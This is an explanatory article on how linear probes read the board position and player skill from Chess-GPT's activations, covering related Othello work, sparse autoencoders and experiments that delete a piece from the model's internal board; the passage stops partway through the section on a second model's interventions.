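# Linear representations of the board and of player skill in chess-playing language models

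## Chess transcripts, next-character prediction and linear probes

Chess-GPT is a pair of small language models that the independent researcher Adam Karvonen trained on written records of chess games. A language model computes the probability of each possible continuation of a text, and Chess-GPT does this one character at a time. Its training text contained only moves, without pictures of the board, rules, or information about the players. Even so, a weighted sum of the numbers inside the trained network can recover which piece is on which square, and another can separate games by weak players from games by strong ones. Karvonen (2024) reported both results in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* and showed that adding or subtracting the matching weights while the network runs changes the moves it produces.

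Chess suits this kind of research because a few lines of code can compute the true board position after any sequence of moves, and because the website that supplied the games recorded every player's rating. Few of the things a general language model might represent have known correct values to compare against.

### The written game

Chess players record games in Portable Game Notation (PGN). The board's columns are lettered a to h and its rows are numbered 1 to 8, so every square has a two-character name. A move is written as a capital letter for the piece (K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop, N for knight; a pawn has no letter) followed by its destination square. In "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", White moves a pawn to e4, Black moves a pawn to e5, and White moves a knight to f3.

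The notation normally leaves out the square the piece came from. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* that if the next move in an opening begins with "B", the text a language model has seen so far may not determine which of White's two bishops is about to move. Whether "Bb5" is legal depends on whether a bishop has a clear diagonal to b5, and so on all the moves played so far. The text doesn't state where the pieces are, so the reader has to work it out from those moves.

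An Elo rating estimates a player's strength from game results. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated D points above an opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw, so a lead of 200 points predicts a score of about 76%. Ratings from separate pools of players do not share a zero point. Chess-GPT's games come from Lichess, a free chess website that publishes its rated games as monthly PGN files, so their ratings cannot be compared directly with those from other sites. Lichess ratings appear to be higher. Karvonen's blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, which preceded the paper, cites a common belief that the gap is a few hundred points.

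### From characters to log-odds

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts. Large language models mostly use fragments of words as tokens, while Chess-GPT uses a vocabulary of 32 single characters. Karvonen estimates that a standard vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have added 25 million parameters to the model.

The network is a transformer. It turns each character into a vector of 512 numbers and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at a single position. Both add their outputs to the vector, so the new vector is the old one plus the output of the attention heads plus the output of the MLP (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence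 Models*). This running total is called the residual stream, and "activations" is the general word for such intermediate numbers. Because the total is a sum, any weighted sum of its entries splits exactly into the contributions of the individual parts, which is one reason researchers like to find information in linear form.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector to a standard size. Call the result h. The unembedding, a final matrix, holds one row of 512 weights for each token, and the model multiplies h with the row u(a) of token a, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The outcome is the token's logit z(a), a raw score. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all 32 tokens. That sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

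log [p(a) / p(b)] = z(a) − z(b) = (u(a) − u(b)) · h

The left side is the log-odds of the two tokens, and the right side is a weighted sum of the entries of h, the last activation vector. The weights are fixed, so the log-odds is linear in h. Each pair of tokens has its own direction in the 512-dimensional space, u(a) − u(b), and moving h along that direction raises the log-odds in proportion to the distance moved. If the logit of "f" exceeds that of "c" by 2, then "f" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "c".

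This relation follows from how the output is constructed, so it holds even for an untrained network with random weights. Karvonen's code repository, *chess_llm_interpretability*, shows that Chess-GPT normalises the residual stream just before the unembedding, dividing it by a positive factor that depends on the vector itself. The log-odds is therefore exactly linear in the normalised vector h, but in terms of the raw residual stream it is a linear function divided by that factor, which can change the size of the log-odds but not its sign.

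### What Chess-GPT learned from, and how well it plays

Karvonen downloaded 16 million games from Lichess, about 6.5 billion characters, and trained two transformers on them. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Both have a 512-dimensional residual stream and eight attention heads per layer, and both read at most 1,023 characters, enough for roughly 92 turns. After each character, training compares the model's probabilities with the character that comes next and adjusts the weights to make that character more probable. Training ran for 600,000 steps of 100 text blocks each, or about nine passes through the data. The smaller model took 72 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the larger took 38 hours on four.

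The 8-layer model makes legal moves 99.6% of the time and the 16-layer model 99.8%. Karvonen tested their strength against the chess engine Stockfish 16 at level 0, its weakest setting. The smaller model scored 46% and the larger 64%, with draws counted as half. Stockfish's developers rate level 0 at 1,320 Elo with 120 seconds per move, but Karvonen allowed it only 0.1 seconds. In matches of 1,000 games, the engine at 0.1 seconds still scored 45% against itself at 10 seconds, so about 1,300 seems a fair estimate. With that rating for Stockfish, the Elo formula gives roughly 1,270 for the smaller model and 1,400 for the larger. The training games average 1,690 on Lichess, where ratings are higher for the same strength, so the gap in skill between the models and the people they learned from is smaller than the difference in ratings.

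Chess-GPT does not play by reciting whole games from its training set. Karvonen took a random sample of 100 games that the model had played and found that by the tenth turn, after twenty moves in all, none of them matched a training game. The code in *chess_llm_interpretability* checks this by cutting each game after twenty moves and searching for the same string among all the training games. The model could still be reusing shorter remembered fragments, and a new text is not always a new position, since different move orders can lead to the same board. But a model that had only stored transcripts would have no matching game to continue after those twenty moves, and Chess-GPT goes on making legal moves.

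A leak of player ratings would be more damaging to the results on player skill. PGN files usually open with header lines in square brackets, and in the Lichess files these include both players' ratings, labeled WhiteElo and BlackElo. If those lines had stayed in the training text, reading skill from the activations would amount to recovering a number already in the network's input.

Chess-GPT's training text did not include the players' ratings. Its vocabulary has only the 32 characters needed to write the games: the ten digits, the letters a to h, the five piece letters, a capital O for castling, signs for capture, check, checkmate and promotion, a hyphen, a full stop, a space, and the semicolon that Karvonen put before each game. The token numbers in a test case in *chess_llm_interpretability* match this list exactly in ASCII order. The vocabulary has no brackets, quotation marks, W or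 E, so the text could not contain the label "WhiteElo". It could contain a bare number such as 1690, but the blog post reports that Karvonen made every training batch begin with ";1.", the semicolon followed immediately by the first move. In the data for the probes, the ratings are in a separate column from the text that the model reads. Anything Chess-GPT represents about skill therefore comes from the moves.

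### Linear probes and steering

A probe is a second, much simpler model that takes a network's activations as input and predicts some property of interest. A linear probe does so with weighted sums. To read one square of the chessboard after a given layer, Karvonen uses

P = softmax(A · W)

where A holds the 512 activations and W is a table of weights with 13 columns, one for a blank square and one for each of the twelve kinds of white and black piece. Every square and every layer gets its own W. The network stays frozen while the probe learns its weights from games with known boards, and other games then serve as the test.

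The probe's formula has the same form as the unembedding followed by softmax. Each column of W is a direction in activation space, and under the probe the log-odds of "knight on f3" against "f3 blank" are a linear function of the activations. Unlike the unembedding, which is part of the network and whose logits determine the character it outputs, the probe is attached by the researcher after the network has been trained, and no later layer receives its output.

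Researchers use linear probes, even though more flexible ones would usually score higher, because a flexible probe might compute the board position itself. The position of the pieces is not a linear function of the move text, so if a weighted sum of activations gives it correctly, the network has already done most of the computing. Researchers also train the same probe on a network with random weights, because even an untrained network passes on some information about the moves it has read. They attribute only the trained network's improvement over this baseline to learning.

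High accuracy on such a test does not show that the network uses what the probe reads. Probing, in the words of Nanda and colleagues, "is correlational, not causal". Information may lie in the residual stream as a by-product that no later layer picks up, or the probe may have latched onto something that merely accompanies the property in the data. To find out, one has to change the activations and watch the output. Steering is the simplest way to do this: while the model runs, the researcher adds a fixed vector to the residual stream,

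x′ = x + αd

where d is a direction and the number α sets how hard to push. The direction can come from a probe's weights. It can also come from contrastive activations, where one averages the activations over games by strong players, does the same for weak players, and subtracts the second average from the first. If the moves then change as the supposed meaning of d predicts, the case for use becomes much better.

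### Earlier work on chess and Othello

The approach grew out of a simpler question, whether a model trained only on moves tracks the board at all. Toshniwal and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 chess games and tested it through its predictions alone. Their notation writes each move as a starting square and an ending square, such as f1b5, with one token per square. Given a game followed by "f1", the model therefore predicts where the piece on f1 will move. Its top prediction was a legal destination 97.7% of the time when the prompt gave the square the player actually moved from, and 91.9% when it gave the square of another movable piece. The first figure fell to 74.0% with only 15,000 training games. These results are good evidence that the model tracks the board, but they do not show what form the information takes inside the network.

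Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, studied that question in Othello, a simpler game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and each new disc flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. The team trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that a player can fill. The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorization could not explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the team removed from the training data every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible.

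Their probes classified each square as black, white or empty. A small non-linear network got the error down to 1.7%, but linear probes never got below 20%, not far from the 27 to 29% for an untrained model. Li and colleagues concluded that if Othello-GPT represents the board, it does not do so in a simple linear form. They also showed that the representation affects the model's output. When they used gradient descent to alter the activations until the non-linear probe's output matched a changed board, the model's predictions followed the changed board.

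Nanda and colleagues found that the labels were the problem. They trained linear probes on the same model to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and the probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for black and white. Let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when the product s·m is +1. Because s flips every turn, m alone gives almost no information about colour over a whole game. If the network stores m along one direction and s along another, a linear probe can recover either of them but not their product, whereas a non-linear probe can compute the product.

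With the right labels, Nanda and colleagues could steer the model by adding a vector to the residual stream. They pushed it towards "mine" on a square that held an opponent's disc, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The push reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 of the earlier gradient method. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to other model families, training seven models from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and reported further evidence that such models learn a representation of the board.

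A linear probe can read information from a model that the model does not use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) showed this with smaller versions of Othello-GPT. Linear probes could read the board from a single-layer model about as well as from the first layer of the 8-layer model. Interventions along the probe's directions showed that the choice of next move did not depend on this information in the single-layer model, but did in a four-layer one. Interventions also need controls. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* found a direction for pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing its king, in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. Shifting the activations along this direction changed the model's evaluation of positions, but two control tests weakened the case that the pin itself caused the change.

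When Karvonen began, linear probes had worked well on the Othello-GPT model trained on random games but poorly on the one trained on human games. This left open whether clean internal boards arise only from artificial data, in which case they would be little evidence about models trained on human writing. Karvonen suspected that the human dataset, at around 130,000 games, was too small, and chose chess because Lichess could supply 120 times as many. Unlike random games, human games also reflect the players' skill, and a model that estimates this skill can better predict what comes next. Skill is therefore a latent variable, meaning that it shapes the text without appearing in it.

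### The question of straight directions

The unembedding and softmax give each of the 32 characters a straight direction, but they don't guarantee one for the board or the rating. "White knight on f3" and "rated above 2,000" are not tokens, so the unembedding has no row for them and training never scores the network on them. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), by contrast, is a benchmark whose training target is the complete state of the game after every move. Chess-GPT's training requires only that the right information reach the log-odds of the next character in some form. The layers in between are non-linear, so they could store the board in a form that no weighted sum can recover, as seemed to be true of the colours of Othello discs when they were labelled black and white. A straight direction for a quantity that is never a predicted token therefore needs another explanation.

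## Reading the pieces from the activations

The evidence that Chess-GPT represents the board linearly comes from linear probes that Karvonen trained on the frozen network. Each probe predicts the contents of one square, so a layer needs 64 of them. A probe multiplies the 512 activations after its layer by a 512 × 13 weight matrix, applies softmax, and picks the most probable of the 13 possible contents. Because the probes work separately, their combined predictions can include two white kings or none.

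Each layer has two groups of 64 tables, one for positions where White is about to move and one for positions where Black is. White's pieces are therefore always "mine" in the first group and always "yours" in the second, which gives the probes the labels that had worked in Othello. The 128 tables contain about 850,000 weights per layer. The probes were trained with five passes through 10,000 games and tested on another 10,000. Neither set is in Chess-GPT's training data.

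A probe also needs a point in the text where the board is well defined. Partway through "Nf3", the text does not yet show where the knight will land. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), who later studied the same model in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, also noted that a linear probe can read little about the board at some characters. They took their readings at the full stop after each move number, where White is about to move.

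### Accuracy by layer and by piece

The probe on the 16-layer model classified 99.6% of squares correctly at its best layer, and the probe on the 8-layer model classified 99.1% correctly at its best layer. The same probes on networks of the same shape with random weights reached 74.7% and 75.0%.

The pieces could be read most accurately from the sixth of 8 layers in the smaller model and the twelfth of 16 in the larger. As Karvonen points out, the larger model takes twice as many layers to reach a board of similar accuracy. Perhaps it isn't surprising that the larger model doesn't compute the board earlier and leave more layers for choosing a move, since nothing in the training rewards doing so if the remaining layers are already enough.

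Accuracy per square gives a correct "blank" the same weight as a correct "queen". At least half of the squares are blank in every chess position, so a probe that labelled every square "blank" would be at least 50% accurate. Its F1 score would be zero for every piece, because F1 is calculated separately for each class. For the class "my knight", precision is the share of squares given that label that really hold one of my knights, and recall is the share of squares holding my knights that the probe labels correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

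| Content of the square | 8 layers | 8 layers, untrained | 16 layers | 16 layers, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.993 | 0.821 | 0.997 | 0.818 |
| My king | 0.998 | 0.684 | 0.997 | 0.644 |
| Opponent's king | 0.985 | 0.658 | 0.983 | 0.667 |
| My queen | 0.992 | 0.569 | 0.998 | 0.570 |
| Opponent's queen | 0.986 | 0.573 | 0.986 | 0.576 |
| My rook | 0.986 | 0.635 | 0.995 | 0.646 |
| Opponent's rook | 0.973 | 0.638 | 0.987 | 0.647 |
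| My bishop | 0.994 | 0.489 | 0.998 | 0.475 |
| Opponent's bishop | 0.985 | 0.480 | 0.996 | 0.480 |
| My knight | 0.991 | 0.519 | 0.997 | 0.499 |
| Opponent's knight | 0.986 | 0.494 | 0.993 | 0.473 |
| My pawn | 0.997 | 0.641 | 0.994 | 0.631 |
| Opponent's pawn | 0.980 | 0.604 | 0.997 | 0.602 |

These scores, measured at the sixth layer of the smaller model and the twelfth of the larger, rule out the possibility that the probes do well on blank squares but badly on pieces. The probes score higher on the pieces of the player to move than on the opponent's, for every kind of piece in the 8-layer model and every kind but pawns in the 16-layer model. This may be because the next characters describe a move by one of that player's pieces, so errors about those pieces increase the training loss more.

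### What an untrained network gives away

A probe can get three squares in four right even when the network has random weights, because the activations still carry information about the game. The network adds a vector for each character's place in the text, so its activations give a good indication of how far the game has gone, along with some trace of the recent characters. Near the start of a game almost every piece is on its starting square, and later on the probe can predict each square's most common content at that stage.

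The table's columns for untrained models fit this account. Kings and rooks, which often stay on their starting squares for a long time, score about 0.65, while bishops and knights, which move early and are often captured, score just under 0.5.

So the baseline controls for everything that a weighted sum can extract from the characters and their positions before any learning. Karvonen and colleagues made the comparison stricter by leaving out blank squares and all pieces still on their starting squares. The F1 of the probe on the trained 8-layer model fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, while a probe on an untrained network of the same shape scored 0.26. This gap is better evidence of learning than the one between 99% and 75%, because the location of a piece that has moved can't be inferred from the stage of the game.

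### How often the whole board is right

A legal move can depend on many squares at once, so one would also like to know how often all 64 readings are correct together. If errors on different squares were independent, the chance would be the accuracy per square multiplied by itself 64 times:

0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77 and 0.991⁶⁴ ≈ 0.56

On this assumption, the board read from the 16-layer model contains an error almost a quarter of the time, and the board read from the 8-layer model almost half the time. A reader who saw only the 99% figure would probably expect far fewer errors.

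Part of the objection holds without the assumption. However the errors are distributed, the average number of wrong squares per board is 64 × 0.004 ≈ 0.26 for the larger model and 64 × 0.009 ≈ 0.58 for the smaller. Each board with a mistake has at least one wrong square, so the share of boards with a mistake cannot exceed this average. At least 74% of the larger model's boards and at least 42% of the smaller model's must therefore be entirely correct. The 77% is close to the worst case. In the best case, all the errors are concentrated in a few positions, and about 99% of boards are perfect.

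Real errors probably cluster, because a misplaced piece makes two squares wrong, the one where it stands and the one where the probe puts it. If all errors were of this kind and the misplacements were independent, about 88% and 75% of boards would be entirely right.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained a 12-layer transformer on the same 16 million Lichess games, written as pairs of starting and ending squares, and fitted linear probes to its last layer. The probes were right on 96.98% of all squares and on 91.82% of squares that held a piece or were predicted to hold one. They became steadily worse at placing the pieces as games went on, but accuracy over all squares stayed high because more squares were empty. Giving occupied squares up to 20 times the weight in the probes' training helped only slightly.

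Their result casts doubt on the measure more than on Chess-GPT, whose F1 scores by piece are much higher. Part of the difference may arise because they probed the last layer, whereas Chess-GPT's board can be read most accurately from an earlier one. They also used one probe for both players' turns, with the labels "white" and "black". If errors were independent, an accuracy of 96.98% per square would mean that only about 14% of boards had no mistakes.

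Karvonen reports no whole-board accuracy, and the nearest measurements come from networks trained on a different task. *Chess-World-Model* trains networks directly on the board and counts a position as correct only if every square is right, along with details such as castling rights and move counters. On human games, this accuracy largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters, while on random games of the same length the architectures still differed at the largest size tested, about 43 million. These results do not carry over to Chess-GPT, because training on the board gives a network a direct incentive to get it right. When Balogh and Jelasity added such an incentive by training the network and a linear board probe together, accuracy per square rose from 96.98% to 100.00%, and accuracy on pieces rose to 99.99%. A transformer of this size evidently has room for a complete linear board,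 but training on moves alone did not produce one in its last layer.

The 8-layer Chess-GPT plays a legal move 99.6% of the time, far more often than the board read from its activations would be free of errors if the errors were independent. Both can be true because a wrong reading of a pawn on a7 does not matter when the move is a knight to f3, and some errors may come from the probe rather than the network. Legal play therefore does not prove that the model's internal board is perfect.

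### The same reading in a larger model

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) repeated the experiment with their own model in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. The model has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers, and it was trained on the 94 million bullet and blitz games that people and bots played on Lichess in June 2023. Its vocabulary has 72 tokens: the 64 squares, four pieces for pawn promotion and four special symbols. As in the notation of Toshniwal and colleagues, the text gives the square a piece leaves but not the kind of piece. Of the moves the model recommends, 99.9% are legal.

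The probes have the same 13 classes per square. Here the labels are white and black, but each probe covers only one phase of a move, such as the point just after the starting square of White's move. Within a phase the player to move is nearly always the same, so the labels are roughly equivalent to "mine" and "yours".

The probe's accuracy rises from 78% at the embedding, before the first layer, to 82% after layer 1 and 90% after layer 3. It reaches 95% at layers 6 to 8, then stays at 93 or 94% through the final layer. At the embedding, the vector holds only the current token and its position, so the probe gets 78% of the squares right without any information about earlier moves. This helps to explain the untrained baseline.

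The peak is well below Chess-GPT's 99.6%, although the model is larger and plays legal moves at least as often. The choice of test positions probably explains some of the gap. Davis and colleagues used activations from the last five tokens of each game, when the pieces have moved the most, and some of those tokens fall in the middle of a move. Their result confirms that the board becomes more readable over the layers, up to a peak somewhere past the middle, but it doesn't confirm Chess-GPT's near-perfect accuracy. At 95% accuracy per square, more than three squares on each board are wrong on average.

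They also report something about the weights. A probe for piece type and colour together has weights close to the sum of two separate probes, one for type and one for colour. For a white knight on f3,

w(white knight) ≈ w(knight) + w(white)

If this held exactly, the difference between the columns for a white and a black knight would be w(white) − w(black), the same as for a rook or a pawn on that square. The log-odds of white against black would then depend on a single direction, whatever the piece. Under softmax, given that the square is occupied, the probability of "white knight" would be the probability of "white" times the probability of "knight". Each square would need eight directions for its pieces instead of twelve. Davis and colleagues don't report how close the approximation is, so it is hard to know how well these consequences hold.

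The probes work for two different ways of writing chess, which suggests that the linear board does not depend on the notation. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) made a more direct comparison by training one network on two versions of Othello with identical rules but scrambled move tokens. They compared the two versions' probe directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. At first the directions seemed unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.03. Rotating the whole space raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random probes aligned in the same way.

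### Different move orders, one position

If the activations represent the board, they should depend more on the position than on the moves that led to it. For example, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 and 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5 lead to the same position. Davis and colleagues looked for such cases among 200,000 move sequences and kept the positions that at least ten different sequences had reached. For each layer, they then compared the average cosine similarity between activations for the same position with the average between activations from the whole collection.

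Sequences with the same final position had more similar activations than random pairs at every layer. The difference was 0.04 at the embedding, 0.40 after layer 4 and 0.70 after layer 12. Cohen's d, which divides this difference by the spread among random pairs, grew from 0.5 to 7.6. A permutation test, which repeats the comparison with shuffled groups, gave p < 0.001 for each layer.

The conclusion that the residual stream is "path independent" goes further than the test can establish. Two sequences that reach the same position usually contain the same moves in a different order, and they end at the same stage of the game. A network that stored only an unordered list of moves would also pass the test. A harder test would compare each position with similar ones, such as boards that differ by one piece after almost the same moves.

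The activations of sequences with the same board grow more similar up to the last layer, but the pieces are easiest to read at layers 6 to 8. Near the output, two sequences with the same board have the same legal moves and probably similar predictions, which alone would make their activations similar. The middle layers are therefore more informative about the board, and Cohen's d is already between 3.6 and 6.4 there.

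Complete path independence would be undesirable, because a model must keep some of the game's history to predict moves well. Whether a player may still castle depends on whether the king or rook has moved, so two games can reach the same arrangement of pieces with different castling rights.

### Sparse autoencoders as readers of the board

A linear probe finds what its designer asks for. One might worry that, with 13 labels for each square and hundreds of thousands of weights, the supervision does part of the work. A sparse autoencoder has no labels. It learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum,

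x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

in which the d's are fixed directions, called features, b is a constant vector, and the coefficients f are zero or positive. Training penalises active coefficients, so that only a few features take part in any one sum. If one of them turns out to be active just when a knight stands on f3, no chess label put it there.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders, with 4,096 or 8,192 features each, on Chess-GPT's activations after layer 6. They compared the features with 768 yes-or-no statements, one for each piece on each square, using two measures. For coverage, they found the feature that best matched each statement and averaged the F1 scores. For reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find features for which a given statement was true at least 95% of the time the feature was active. On another 1,000 games, they placed the corresponding piece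 wherever such a feature was active and computed the F1 score of the resulting board.

The best autoencoders scored 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction, while linear probes scored 0.98 on both. On a network with random weights, the autoencoders scored 0.11 and 0.01. The gap between autoencoders and probes is large, but its exact size is uncertain because a breakdown by concept in the same paper gives lower autoencoder scores for the trained network, 0.41 and 0.67.

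Reconstruction is higher than coverage because many features stand for combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. This feature is active only when there is a knight on f3, but it misses every position with that knight and no pawn on e4, so it has a poor F1 score as a knight detector. Several such features together can cover most positions with the knight. Unsupervised training therefore partly recovers the board from the network's activations, though not with one feature for each piece and square.

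The reconstruction score depends heavily on which pieces it includes. For an autoencoder trained after layer 1, where probes find very little of the board, the score was 0.01. It rose to 0.52 when Karvonen and colleagues also counted the pieces on their starting squares.

Neither method detects every concept reliably. The linear probe detected whether the player to move had a fork (an attack on two pieces at once) with an F1 of 0.68, and whether a pin was on the board with an F1 of 0.67. The best autoencoder results were 0.38 and 0.33. These concepts depend on relations between several squares, and a network that represents all the pieces linearly may not represent every such relation linearly.

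Davis and colleagues tried to improve the autoencoders' results by adding labels. They trained one autoencoder per layer, with 12,288 features, and fitted a linear probe to its coefficients instead of the original activations. The probe's accuracy peaked at 88%, at layer 10. Through layer 5 it stayed at 77 or 78%, no better than the probe on the bare embedding, while the probe on the original activations had already reached 93%. On average about 14 features were active at a time, which leaves little room for a separate feature for each of up to 32 pieces.

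They suspect that the main trouble is features that mix unrelated aspects of the position, rather than lost information, since the autoencoder is trained only to give a good approximation with few active features. But a supervised probe can combine the features in any weighted sum, so mixing alone would not stop it from recovering the board. Some information about the board must be either missing from the coefficients or encoded in them nonlinearly. For reading known quantities such as the pieces, the plain probe is simpler and better.

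Features can also seem to represent the board when they depend on the notation. Kutasov and Steinberg's five-day project, *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, examined 30 features that had seemed to detect check perfectly. PGN marks a check with a plus sign, which is redundant because the position already determines whether the king is in check. When Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the sign, the 30 features almost never became active, although the king was still in check. The model still made a legal move about 60% of the time, so it had some other information about the threat. Almost half of all the features they studied were active mainly at one part of the notation, such as after a full stop.

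The untrained baseline would not have exposed this shortcut. Autoencoders on a random network scored 0.13 and 0.00 for check, because a random network does not carry the plus sign forward in a usable form, whereas a trained one can learn to. A score well above the baseline shows that training made a quantity readable, but the network may still have copied it from the text. Copying would reveal much less about the positions of the pieces. When a knight moves from f3 to d4, the game record usually reads just "Nd4", with no mention of f3, which is now empty. Karvonen's probes still identify blank squares with an F1 above 0.99.

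## Removing a piece from the model's internal board

To test whether Chess-GPT uses the board that the probes read, Karvonen deleted a piece from the model's activations and checked whether the next moves fit a board without that piece. The game text stays the same, so any systematic change in the moves must come from the edit.

### One pawn, step by step

In Karvonen's example, White is to move and Chess-GPT's most probable continuation advances the pawn on c2 to c3. Karvonen takes the weights for "my pawn" from the probe for c2, scales them to a vector of length 1, and subtracts a multiple of it from the residual stream:

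x′ = x − α · w(my pawn on c2)

The edited model then continues the unaltered game record. Karvonen samples five moves at temperature 1.0, so each character is drawn with the probability the model assigns it. A chess program checks whether the moves are legal on a board without the c2 pawn. On that board, moving the pawn is illegal, but a white queen on d3 can move to c2, which the pawn occupies on the real board.

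Deleting the piece that the model is about to move makes the model's most probable move illegal, so an edit that fails gets a low score. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a blog post about the experiment, Karvonen points out that deleting a random piece would leave most legal moves legal, and that the model would probably not have moved that piece anyway. An edit with no effect would then score almost as well as a successful one.

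### Five thousand deletions

Karvonen repeated the procedure on 5,000 positions. The table gives the percentage of sampled moves that were legal on each board.

| Model | Real board | Board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |

The baseline for the edit is about 41%, the share of the unedited model's moves that are legal on the board without the piece. Nothing in this model's text or activations indicates that the piece is gone, and most of its illegal moves are attempts to move it. Some of its moves are still legal because sampling sometimes picks a different piece. With the edit, the scores are 92.0% and 90.4%, far above the baseline.

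However, this rise by itself could have a less interesting explanation. Subtracting the vector might only make moves by the c2 pawn less probable, without affecting anything else that depends on the pawn. The score on the altered board would still rise, because the remaining moves would be legal on both boards.

The results on the real board count against this explanation. If the edit only discouraged one piece from moving, the edited model would still make legal moves on the real board, but its legal-move rate there fell to 85.4% in the larger model and 81.8% in the smaller one. Karvonen attributes the fall to moves into squares occupied on the real board, such as the queen's move to c2. In the larger model, 14.6% of moves are illegal on the real board and only 8.0% are illegal on the altered one, so at least 6.6% are legal only if the piece is gone. In the smaller model, at least 8.6% are.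 Without the edit, at most 0.1% and 0.2% of moves could be of this kind, because the unedited models make hardly any illegal moves on the real board. The subtraction therefore changes where the model moves other pieces, as removing a pawn should.

### Where to edit, and how strongly

These results come from editing several layers at once: layers 4 to 7 in the smaller model, and every second layer from 5 to 13 in the larger one. Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the smaller model, using larger multiples of the vector:

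| Layer edited | Legal on the altered board (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 |

The best layer comes within five points of the multi-layer result. (The paper's table puts the 85.5% under layer 5 and its caption under layer 4, probably because one of them counts from zero.)

Editing at layer 1 reduces the share of legal moves to 7.7%, from 41% with no edit. The board is hard to read this early, so the probe's vector probably matches the pawn poorly, and a large push along it disrupts other information in the activations. Editing at layer 8 leaves the share close to the baseline. Only the final rescaling and the unembedding come after that layer, so subtracting the vector there can affect the next character only directly. This small effect suggests that successful edits work through the layers between the edit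 and the output, which compute different moves from the altered board.

The multiplier α matters as much as the layer. If α is too small, the model keeps making the same illegal moves, and if α is too large, it outputs random characters. When Karvonen tried a range of values for each position and kept one that worked, about 98% of moves were legal. Karvonen presents this figure as an upper bound, because choosing the value requires first checking the moves against the altered board. With enough attempts, some would also succeed by luck.

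One way to choose α without looking at the answer is to aim for a fixed reading on the probe. Let P be the probe's weight vector for the piece and V the vector to subtract. After the edit, the probe's logit is x · P − α(V · P). Setting this equal to a target t gives

α = (x · P − t) / (V · P)

Choosing α for each position to bring the probe's output to −10 worked well, but the results were one or two percentage points worse than with the same α for every position. Shifting the output to the same value evidently does not always have the same effect on the model's moves. Adding the "blank" vector as well should move the probe's output further toward "blank", but it made the edits less successful. Karvonen also tried gradient descent, the method of the original Othello experiments, but it did no better than plain subtraction.

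Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, measured how the best size changes during a game. They used the 12-layer model described above, whose tokens are squares, and edited 500 games at sizes from 0 to 2. The size η is the length of the added vector relative to the length of the normalised activations. They found a narrow range of workable sizes, centred at approximately

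H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x)

for move x. The centre is about 0.56 at x = 1 and 0.33 at x = 3, after which it stays close to 0.3. With a suitable size, about 92% of the model's probability went to legal continuations on the altered board. The first move is an exception, since it needs a larger edit and tolerates one that is much too large. Davis and Sukthankar suggest that later activations hold finer detail, which a large vector overwrites.

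### What happens to the other pawns

In Karvonen's example, the edit removed the c2 pawn from a map of the probes' readings, but it also made White's other pawns less distinct. Karvonen calls the edit "fairly crude" in the blog post.

Some blurring is to be expected from the geometry. Subtracting α · w(c2 pawn) changes the probe's logit for a pawn on d2 by

−α · w(d2 pawn) · w(c2 pawn)

which is zero only if the two vectors are perpendicular. With twelve kinds of piece and 64 squares there are 768 piece directions, and a space of 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular ones. Some overlap is therefore unavoidable, and neighbouring pawns, which are often on the board at the same time, are plausible candidates for it.

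It is unclear how much this blurring affects play. The map shows the probes' readings, and the later layers may respond to somewhat different directions, along which the other pawns are still clear. But the blurring may also cause some of the 8 to 10% of moves that remain illegal after the edit. An overall legal-move rate can't distinguish these two possibilities. That would require counting how often the edited model makes a move that is illegal because of a piece other than the deleted one.

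### Half a million edits in a second model

Davis and colleagues tested the method on a much larger scale, with 498,058 interventions on the model with square tokens. At every fifth token from the 5th to the 35th, they found the square the model favoured and subtracted the probe vector for the piece on it, with size η = 0.5.

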